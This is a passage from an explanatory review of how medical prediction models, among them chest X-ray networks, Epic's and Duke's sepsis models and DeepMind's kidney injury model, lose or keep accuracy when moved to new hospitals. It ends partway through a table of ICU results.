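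Even bare outlines of the organs gave 88.6 percent. An outline contains no scanner noise or compression traces, so part of the signal probably comes from the patients' bodies or from how technicians position them. Dack and Dai raise the possibility of hidden demographic differences. If that is right, cleaning the images will not remove the signal completely.

Models pretrained on large general collections also encode information about an X-ray's source. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public models using 20,000 X-rays from 79 sites. A simple classifier using the models' internal representations identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 86 percent accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 47 percent accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer would have given 32 and 20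 percent, respectively.

None of this shows that the models use information about the hospital to predict disease. In a dataset from one hospital, the hospital is the same for every patient, so it cannot help predict who is ill, though departments and scanners within it can. Compton and colleagues found that even networks trained at a single hospital had representations that distinguished the other hospitals almost perfectly. This information becomes useful for prediction, and therefore harmful elsewhere, when developers pool data from hospitals with different rates of disease.

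Estimates of how much performance drops at a new hospital vary widely. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on the Boston images, and their AUROCs at Stanford were only 0.50 to 0.58, barely better than chance. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Boston images, using a modified form of the public models' representations, and the average AUROC fell by only 0.077 at Stanford and 0.040 at NIH.

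The smaller losses are more believable. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, and their results vary widely between similar networks. Two closely related networks trained on Stanford images scored 0.88 and 0.54 on the Spanish images. That gap looks more like the result of unstable training or a data preparation problem than a difference between hospitals. Other recent studies also report modest losses. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose average AUROC was 0.994 on data from the institution that developed it and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals in Thailand.

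A model's ranking of images transfers well to other hospitals, but its cutoffs may not. At the cutoffs chosen at home, the Thai system found 82 percent of cases across the 13 hospitals, but only 67 percent of atelectasis cases. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, reported a more extreme case with networks trained at NIH. On the eight findings that Stanford's labels also covered, one network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. But its sensitivity for edema fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8 percent, or one of the 121 Stanford images with edema. Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was above 0.82, so a new cutoff would have recovered many of the missed cases. Choosing that cutoff requires some labeled images from Stanford, which collecting more images at NIH would not have provided.

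The same networks scored higher in Hanoi, where their average AUROC on ten shared findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels explain the increase, since five radiologists had agreed on each Vietnamese label while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. A higher score at a new hospital can result solely from more accurate test labels.

The little evidence on removing the hospital signal from a model's representations is not encouraging. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) penalized a network during pretraining for representations that revealed whether an image came from NIH or Stanford. A classifier could then identify the source 85 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. The AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.78 to 0.72 on images from a public contest and varied much more from run to run. It rose on a set of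 Stanford images that contained only eight pneumonia cases.

### Why one more hospital is not diversity

These studies show why more data from one hospital may not help elsewhere, but they can't show that it is useless, because none of them trained networks on steadily larger samples. Zech and colleagues constructed five sets of equal size, and internal AUROC ranged from 0.739 to 0.899 across them. The rule that produced the higher scores was useless in Indiana. Networks trained on a hundred times as many images with the same imbalance would presumably have learned the same rule.

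The results also complicate the case for diverse training data. In the hemoglobin example, averaging in a second hospital always reduces the expected error. But a network trained on two hospitals can instead learn a separate rate of disease for each, and neither rate applies to a third hospital.

Training on scans from exactly two hospitals is particularly risky. If one has more pneumonia than the other, every visible difference between their scans (the markers, the scanner, the image compression) helps predict pneumonia. Suppose 5 percent of the hospital group's own patients have pneumonia, and all 5,000 outside scans come from one lung clinic where 30 percent do. The network can learn to associate the clinic's make of scanner with high risk. At a new hospital with the same scanner and ordinary patients, it would overstate everyone's risk.

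If the 5,000 scans came from 20 hospitals, the same make of scanner would probably appear at some hospitals with high rates of pneumonia and some with low rates, so it would be a much weaker predictor of pneumonia. This is a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a network could still memorize 20 separate rates. Compton and colleagues combined data from at most two hospitals and list larger combinations as future work. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), which cites their results, uses intensive care records to study when to add a data source.

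## Sepsis prediction in American hospitals

Health records reflect the hospital they come from even more than X-rays do, because staff decide what to measure, which tests to order and how to record the results. Perhaps the most widely used American model built on such records predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

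Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of health record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk of sepsis. The penalty keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. The inputs include vital signs, lab results, existing illnesses, medications and procedures. The weights are the same at every hospital.

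Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters (single visits or hospital stays) from only three health systems, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC that Epic reported as 0.76 to 0.83.

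### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was only 0.63.

The researchers counted any score of 6 or higher as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18 percent of the total, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 cases, 67 percent of all sepsis cases. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it caught, and it found only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. If staff reassessed a patient at every high score, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed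 sepsis in the next four hours, according to the researchers' estimate quoted by Patient Safety Solutions.

Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced alerts, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67 percent and left the AUROC at 0.63.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures doesn't only reflect differences between hospitals. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise. A billing code doesn't record the hour sepsis began, so a score that rose after treatment had started can count as a correct prediction. The Michigan team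 used criteria that included signs of organ failure and their timing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation of version 1 that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The timing of a prediction matters at least as much. Dutta and colleagues also cite a later Michigan study in which version 1 had an AUROC of 0.62 overall but only 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on scores from before treatment began. One of the model's predictors was antibiotic use. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this input resembles the chest drain that reveals a collapsed lung. It may predict the diagnosis well without providing an early warning.

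*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83. These two figures come from the pre-treatment analysis and the diagnosis-code evaluation, so the extremes probably reflect how researchers counted cases as much as differences between the hospitals.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem by testing version 1 at nine hospitals in a single network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital:

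| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The model was nearly useless at hospitals A and B and mediocre at C and I. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple health conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. For example, a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count are common on a cancer ward, so they are weaker signs of sepsis there than in someone with a sprained ankle.

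A higher sepsis rate alone would not lower the AUROC, as the blood clot example showed, so it is probably a sign of sicker patients rather than the cause. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC also depends heavily on hospitals A and B. It is about −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. The AUROC was much lower at hospital H than at D, E or F, even though H had less sepsis. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of cancer, multiple conditions and sepsis rate, which presumably tend to occur together.

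Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan, covering 922,754 encounters in all. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). They estimated that 99.7 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. With tens of thousands of encounters per hospital, chance accounts for very little of the variation, so even modest differences would produce a high percentage. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the model. The pooled AUROC comes from only two organizations, so it may not be typical of the hundreds of hospitals that adopted version 1.

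The performance of some of Epic's other models dropped much less in outside tests, even though the company also trains them on data from a small number of hospitals. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's. A model that predicts death in intensive care scored 0.89 at the Mayo Clinic, compared with 0.90 in Epic's tests. This may be because hospitals record deaths and transfers in much the same way but identify sepsis differently. But Epic's end-of-life model also predicts death, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to a pooled 0.76. Two of its three outside tests included only cancer patients, and it scored 0.82 in the third, which covered older adults in general.

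### Version 2 and local fine-tuning

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic again developed it with data from three health systems, but each customer can now train it on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this. Epic chooses the inputs and settings, and the hospital matches the inputs to its own records. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 were still using version 1.

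Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study at Michigan, also led the largest test of the new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had fine-tuned version 2 on its own records and put it into use. They used the Sepsis-3 consensus definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold at each that would catch 60 percent of cases.

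| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
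| Patients with an alert who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUROC therefore rose by at least 0.17 at the site where version 1 did worst, and by at most 0.08 at the site where it did best. We would expect this pattern if local data corrected for differences between hospitals.

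The improvement can't all be attributed to local data, though, because Epic made other changes at the same time. It replaced the logistic regression with decision trees and addressed concerns about the old model's predictors, including the antibiotics, and about its training labels. Version 2 was trained to predict Sepsis-3, the definition that the researchers then used to test both versions. It was also the version whose alerts the staff saw. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which are part of how the study identified sepsis, so some predictions could have counted as correct because of the alerts themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

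*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) compared several types of model trained on the same admissions to Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Penalized logistic regression, the method behind version 1, had an AUROC of 0.822, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.836. If Epic's switch to boosted trees made a similarly small difference, it explains little of the 0.17 gain. This is only a rough guide, because boosted trees differ from random forests and Duke is one hospital. The new predictors and labels, as well as the local data, could still explain the gain.

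Researchers have not yet tested version 2, as trained on Epic's three health systems, at a fourth system before and after fine-tuning it there. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not do this because all four of their sites had fine-tuned the model before using it. Each site had supplied training data for its own copy of the model, so the study was strictly an internal validation on later patients, although they call it external. How well version 2 works at a hospital that has supplied no data therefore remains unknown.

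Local fine-tuning is still a sensible remedy, since only data from the new hospital removes the part of the error that is specific to it, but small hospitals need longer to collect enough data. The Michigan site had 32,642 encounters in four months, so it could meet Epic's recommended minimum in less than half a year. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two small hospitals that serve remote areas had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost three years to meet the minimum.

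Small hospitals in a large health system may be able to share a model trained on data from the whole system, though this doesn't help independent hospitals. Dutta and colleagues studied version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that trained one copy of the model on about 250,000 encounters from across its hospitals. On later patients, the AUROC was 0.88 at its academic hospitals, 0.90 at its community hospitals and 0.89 at its two small hospitals.

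### Thresholds that do not transfer

A nurse sees only an alert or no alert, so in practice the threshold matters as much as the ranking. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, and no single threshold would have given all four sites the same sensitivity. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold, while Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's but also raised more false alarms.

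These differences remained even after local fine-tuning, which might have been expected to put the sites on a common scale. But the scores are not probabilities, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis. Each hospital therefore needs its own labeled cases to set the threshold, as with the chest X-ray networks at Stanford.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, which affects the model in a way that no threshold can fix. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and Epic advises ignoring those scores. The model therefore had no usable score for 9.8 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent at Michigan, because they met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count. The study left these patients out, so its sensitivity figures are too high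 for sepsis cases as a whole.

Fine-tuning has made the model better at ranking patients, but sepsis is rare enough that most alerts are still false, even with a well-chosen threshold. When the model predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case.

### A model from one hospital that transferred

The best model in Duke's comparison was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.88. Bedoya and colleagues developed it on 42,979 admissions from October 2014 to December 2015, using 86 variables, including vital signs, lab results and medications. The network tracks changes in these variables over time, and a statistical method estimates their values between measurements. Duke began using the model in November 2018 under the name Sepsis Watch.

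Bedoya and colleagues expected that other institutions would probably have to retrain the model or even develop new ones. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested the original model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. For each department, the table gives the AUROC and the share of sepsis cases the model caught at a cutoff of 0.6 on its 0-to-1 scale.

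| Emergency department | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cases caught at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 3.8% | 0.919 | 84% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 3.7% | 0.906 | 82% |
| Green | 22,893 | 1.0% | 0.960 | 91% |
| Wadsworth | 12,737 | 1.9% | 0.928 | 86% |

All four AUROCs are higher than the 0.88 from Duke's internal validation. One cutoff also worked about equally well at all four departments, unlike the thresholds for version 2 of Epic's model. But these departments belong to one health system in one part of Ohio, and the study doesn't compare the cutoff's sensitivity at Summa with its sensitivity at Duke.

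Duke used far less data than Epic did for version 1, and Duke's data came from one hospital instead of three health systems. If the amount or diversity of data had determined how well the models transferred, Epic's should have transferred better.

### What could explain the contrast

The mix of patients surely explains part of the difference. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested version 1 on hospitalized patients, while the Summa test included everyone who stayed at least an hour in an emergency department. Most such patients go home, and those who do are fairly easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. When Bedoya and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch on later emergency patients at Duke, including those who went home, its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.94. They attribute the increase to the many low-risk patients.

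The Mass General Brigham data show the same thing for version 2 of Epic's model. Its AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About 70 percent of the patients without sepsis were emergency patients whom the hospital did not admit. AUROC compares each patient with sepsis to each patient without it, so in about 70 percent of comparisons the model only had to rank a patient with sepsis above someone doctors had considered well enough not to admit.

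The nine-hospital study found better performance where sepsis was less common, although Valan and colleagues cite it as finding the opposite. The actual finding fits their own results better, since Sepsis Watch had its highest AUROC at the department with the least sepsis.

The definition of sepsis matters too. Duke and Summa used the same one: at least two signs of inflammation (such as a fever or a fast heart rate), an order for a blood culture, and evidence of organ damage. Sepsis Watch was therefore predicting at Summa what it had been trained to predict at Duke, whereas the Michigan researchers judged version 1 by a different definition from Epic's. Sepsis Watch also had an easier target in one respect, because many of the measurements in the definition are among its inputs, and a patient with a fever and a fast pulse already meets part of the definition.

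Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition by scoring the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one based, like Duke's, on signs of inflammation and organ damage. The model scored highest under the third definition even though it was trained to predict Sepsis-3, so matching the training label was evidently not the biggest factor.

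Neither the patients nor the definition seems to explain the whole difference. The Michigan researchers' definition in 2021 also relied partly on signs of inflammation, and version 1 still scored only 0.63. Dutta and colleagues mention a test of both Epic versions in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor or uninsured patients. Version 1 scored 0.77 there, well above its score at Michigan but far below all four scores at Summa. That test used Sepsis-3, so some of the remaining difference may come from the definition.

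These studies can't establish which predictors helped or hurt transfer, because none of them removed a group of predictors and tested the model again at another hospital. Version 1's use of antibiotics seems like a weakness, but Sepsis Watch also uses medications, along with indicators of which measurements are missing. It transferred even though both depend on local habits.

Valan and colleagues suggest that diverse training data helped, since about 30 percent of Duke's training patients were Black. Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and white patients at Summa's largest department, with AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.918. But Valan and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on a less diverse group, and all the training patients came from one hospital, with the same laboratories and working practices.

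There are also reasons for caution about the Summa result. It comes from one health system, and results differed widely even among the nine hospitals in the Lyons study, which belong to a single network. The Summa study's researchers included people who had developed Sepsis Watch and employees of Cohere Med, the company that licensed it from Duke, whereas the Michigan team had no part in developing Epic's model. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, but Valan and colleagues could not do this because they lacked access to Epic's model.

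## Kidney injury prediction trained on veterans

Duke trained Sepsis Watch on about 43,000 admissions to one hospital. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, used the records of 703,782 patients to build a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects 10 to 20 percent of hospital patients. The records came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs more than a hundred hospitals across the country. The patients were therefore geographically diverse, but about 94 percent of them were men.

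Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. At stage 1, creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 milligrams per deciliter or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level. At stage 2 it has doubled, and at stage 3 it has tripled or reached 4.0 milligrams per deciliter. Creatinine rises only after the damage has begun, so an earlier warning would be valuable. In *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*, Suleyman and King (2019) announced a model meant to provide one. Every six hours, it estimated each patient's risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. It caught 55.8 percent of all episodes, with two false alerts for every true one.

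Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* quotes the DeepMind team's acknowledgment that women made up 6.38 percent of patients and that the model did worse for them. The model caught 44.8 percent of kidney injury episodes in women and 56.0 percent in men. This gap could exist even if the model ranked women as accurately as men, because women at the VA develop kidney injury less often, and a model that correctly gives them lower risks will catch fewer of their cases when both sexes share a cutoff.

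### Rebuilding the model and testing it in Michigan

DeepMind did not release its model, so other researchers could not test it on their own patients. Cao, Zhang and colleagues built an approximation, described in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (2022) and detailed in Cao's dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024). They used records of 278,813 veterans from 118 hospitals and trained the model on 64 percent of them. The VA's computing system lacked the processors needed to train neural networks efficiently, so they used gradient-boosted trees, DeepMind's second-best type of model.

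The copy used 1,467 inputs, none of them billing codes, while DeepMind's model used 3,599. The copy's AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.820 at the VA, while DeepMind reported 0.889 for its own boosted trees and 0.921 for its main neural network. The copy is a weaker model, and some of its faults may not be in the original. Fierce Biotech nevertheless presents the copy's scores for men and women as those of Google's AI.

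The team then tested the copy on 99,248 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, half of them for women. The AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.847, higher than at the VA. For stage 2 or worse, the AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.655.

The team then continued training the model on 33,077 other Michigan stays, a form of local fine-tuning that added 10 trees to the original 160. The table gives the AUROCs of the original and extended models on held-out patients.

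| Outcome | Patients | VA, original | VA, extended | Michigan, original | Michigan, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | Women | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| | Men | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.844 | 0.849 |
| Stage 2 or worse | Women | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.650 | 0.814 |
| | Men | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.662 | 0.824 |
| Stage 3 or worse | Women | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| | Men | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.886 |

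The model's largest drop in performance in Michigan had little to do with sex. For stage 2 or worse, the AUROC fell by 0.11 for both women and men. A shortage of men in the training data can't be the reason, since the VA data included 168,370 of them. The Michigan data then raised both scores by about 0.16. Apparently the model had lacked information about Michigan that mattered as much for predictions about men as for predictions about women.

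Some of the mismatch may come from how the team prepared the records. The team took veterans' existing illnesses from the year before admission, but Michigan patients' illnesses from the current stay. Heart failure appeared in 26 percent of Michigan stays and 14 percent of VA stays, even though the Michigan patients were about 12 years younger on average. More veterans' records would not have helped the model adjust to this kind of difference.

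Cao does not compare the extended model with one trained only on the Michigan stays, so we can't tell how much the veterans' data contributed to its success. The extension also didn't help with kidney injury that requires dialysis, for which the AUROC in Michigan fell from 0.956 to 0.935.

### Whether more women would close the gap

At the VA, the original model was much worse at predicting stage 3 injury in women than in men, with AUROCs of 0.711 and 0.839. The simplest explanation is a lack of examples, since the whole VA dataset contained only 94 women who progressed to stage 3, compared with 2,150 men.

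If that were the reason, and women's kidney injuries looked the same in both health systems, adding data from Michigan women should have improved the model's predictions for women at the VA. The extension included 16,381 stays by women, more than the 10,083 women in the original training data. The gap between the sexes for stage 3 injuries shrank from 0.064 to 0.030 in Michigan, but it grew slightly at the VA, from 0.128 to 0.138.

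The team tested whether different health problems explained the gap in performance between the two groups of women. They selected Michigan women who matched the VA's women in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended model's AUROC for stage 3 was 0.856 for these women, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for women at the VA.

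Cao concludes that differences in how the VA treats women are a more likely explanation than differences between the patients, but doesn't identify which practices are responsible. Suppose VA doctors tested women's creatinine less often than men's. The model would have less information about each woman. Testing women more often would help, but adding records from more women might not, because those records would have the same gaps.

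The evidence against the sample-size explanation is weaker than it looks, because the VA test set contained very few women with stage 3 injury. The model makes a new prediction every six hours, so one patient can account for several positive cases. In the full dataset, 94 women with stage 3 injury accounted for 404 positive cases. The test set had 88 positive cases, probably from only about 20 women. The confidence interval for the extended model's score on VA women runs from 0.63 to 0.75, which is too narrow because it treats repeated predictions for the same woman as independent. The gap could easily have appeared to widen at the VA by chance.

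The matching is also imperfect because the team measured heart failure over different periods in the two health systems, so a Michigan woman with no recorded heart failure may be healthier than a veteran with none. The team matched the women on only four characteristics, which leaves out many others, including why they were in the hospital.

More importantly, the team never varied the number of VA women in the training data. Data from women elsewhere did not make up for whatever was missing, but more data from women at the VA might still have helped. DeepMind's dataset included about 45,000 women, almost three times as many as Cao's, and the model still caught fewer of their episodes. This hints that more data might not help enough. The group-size law from Rolf and colleagues doesn't resolve this either, because it treats all examples from a group as interchangeable, and women in Michigan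 and at the VA evidently were not.

A group that makes up a small share of the training data doesn't always get worse predictions. Veterans whose race the VA had not recorded made up 4.1 percent of the training data, a smaller share than women, but the original model's AUROC for stage 3 was 0.845 for them, compared with 0.819 for white veterans. A group needs its own data to the extent that it differs from the rest, and these patients were probably much like the other veterans in the ways that matter for kidney injury, so the model could learn about them from everyone else's records.

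Cao warns in the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* that performance can drop in a new health system even if the training population is diverse. The VA results support this. The original model's AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals, though chance probably explains part of the range because some hospitals had few test patients.

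### One health system's model at five others

In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues trained boosted trees on data from the University of Kansas Medical Center and tested them at five other health systems in the central United States. Kansas supplied 153,821 hospital stays and the other five about 353,000. All six stored their records in a common format intended to make such studies easier, but only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data were available at all six.

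The model predicted kidney injury of stage 2 or worse with an AUROC of 0.81 on later patients in Kansas. The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 at the other five health systems and was 0.70 on their combined data. For any kidney injury, the AUROC fell from 0.76 in Kansas to 0.69 on the combined data.

The smallest of the five, with only 19,542 stays, provides the clearest comparison between Kansas data and local data. The Kansas model, trained on about 88,000 stays, had an AUROC of 0.71 there for any kidney injury. The same type of model retrained on local data reached 0.83 with far fewer stays, because the data came from where the model was tested. By Rockenschaub and colleagues' check, the Kansas model scored 0.12 below the local one, a larger gap than the 0.05 drop from its score in Kansas.

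To find out why, the researchers compared the most important variables in each health system's own model. Vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, ranked second in Kansas. But the Kansas model identified it by a drug code that none of the other five systems used, so it could not identify which of their patients had received the drug. Vancomycin presumably has the same effect on kidneys everywhere. Adding more Kansas patients would not fix this problem, but translating the codes would, without any new training data.

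Other variables had different relationships with kidney injury at different health systems. In versions of the model without direct measures of kidney function, low hemoglobin was associated with higher risk in Kansas, high hemoglobin was associated with higher risk at one other health system, and hemoglobin had no clear effect at the remaining four. (The paper's discussion reverses the two directions, but its explanation, that severe cases at the second health system had higher recorded hemoglobin, fits the version given here.) Younger patients had a relatively higher risk of moderate or severe injury at five of the six health systems, but age made no significant difference at the sixth. These differences look more like concept shift, which more Kansas data would not correct.

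### Predicting the loss in advance

Song and colleagues proposed a way for a hospital to estimate how much an outside model's performance will drop before adopting it. They start from the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of data. It compares how similar patients from different hospitals are to each other with how similar patients within each hospital are. Their adjusted version also rises sharply when an important variable is missing at the new hospital. For the Kansas model, the 13 most important variables were enough, and the best-fitting line for stage 2 or worse was:

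predicted fall in AUROC = 0.344 × distance − 0.018

A distance of 0.3 gives a predicted fall of about 0.085, from 0.81 to about 0.72. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.95, but it came from only five health systems, and the researchers chose 13 variables because that number gave the highest correlation.

They repeated the analysis with each of the six health systems as the source and with three types of model. The correlation was above 0.9 in 16 of the 18 cases, but the slope of the line varied a good deal. It averaged 0.257, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At a distance of 0.3, that interval corresponds to a loss of 0.01 to 0.12. The method therefore seems better at ranking hospitals by how badly a model will do than at predicting its performance at any one of them.

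Like the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the distance compares only inputs, so it can miss concept shift.

### Other kidney models that changed hospitals

A model from one center can also transfer well. In *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020) tested one on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals in three health systems and found similarly high AUROCs inside and outside the center that developed it. Song and colleagues reported its AUROC as above 0.85 for stage 2 injury within 48 hours. They also noted that its developers selected and prepared the inputs by hand, whereas their own model used nearly everything in the Kansas records. Careful selection may have kept out local codes like the one for vancomycin. The hospitals were all in Illinois, which may also have helped.

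Using a few common inputs doesn't guarantee that a model will work well elsewhere, though. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies published since 2021, including a 2025 Chinese study of a model with only 20 variables. The model's AUROC was 0.85 internally and 0.74 to 0.81 at five other hospitals, and it improved when the researchers retrained the model locally. In five of the seven reviewed studies that reported both internal and external results, no external score was higher than the internal one.

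The type of model and how far ahead it predicts can matter as much as the data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, trained five types of model on the same 83,085 admissions to one Korean hospital and tested them on 68,615 admissions to another. For predictions 48 hours ahead, AUROC fell by 0.05 at the second hospital for logistic regression and by 0.17 for one of the neural networks. At 72 hours, that network's AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.631, while the AUROC for boosted trees fell only from 0.867 to 0.799.

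At the first hospital, all three neural networks beat the two simpler models at every horizon. At the second, both simpler models beat all three networks at 72 hours. Close to the onset of injury, models can use changes in the body that are probably similar everywhere. Three days earlier those signs are faint, and a flexible network may rely more on how the first hospital tests and treats patients. The ranking was different in a small set of American intensive care patients, where the networks did far better than the simpler models at short horizons.

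Data from more hospitals may also help. In a separate study of kidney injury after heart surgery, Cao found that models trained at single centers did worse than models trained across a national network of hospitals. But the network's models were also trained on more patients, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more hospitals from that of more patients.

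## Intensive care records from Europe and the United States

Cao's comparison of heart surgery models could not separate the benefit of more hospitals from that of more patients. Intensive care data is better suited to this because several hospitals have released their intensive care unit (ICU) records to researchers, and one American database covers more than 200 hospitals.

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) combined four databases totalling 334,812 ICU stays. After exclusions, 20,636 stays came from a hospital in Amsterdam, 32,338 from one in Switzerland and 75,652 from one in Boston (the MIMIC database). The other 182,774 came from eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals.

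The researchers trained neural networks to predict death in the ICU, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours. The 52 inputs were mostly vital signs and lab results. The researchers left out medications, procedures and existing illnesses so the networks could not rely on antibiotics or local drug codes. The networks still received information about which measurements were missing, which partly depends on a hospital's habits.

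The table gives the AUROCs for one of the three types of network they tried. "Other three" means training on pooled data from every database except the one used for testing.

| Outcome | Training data | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
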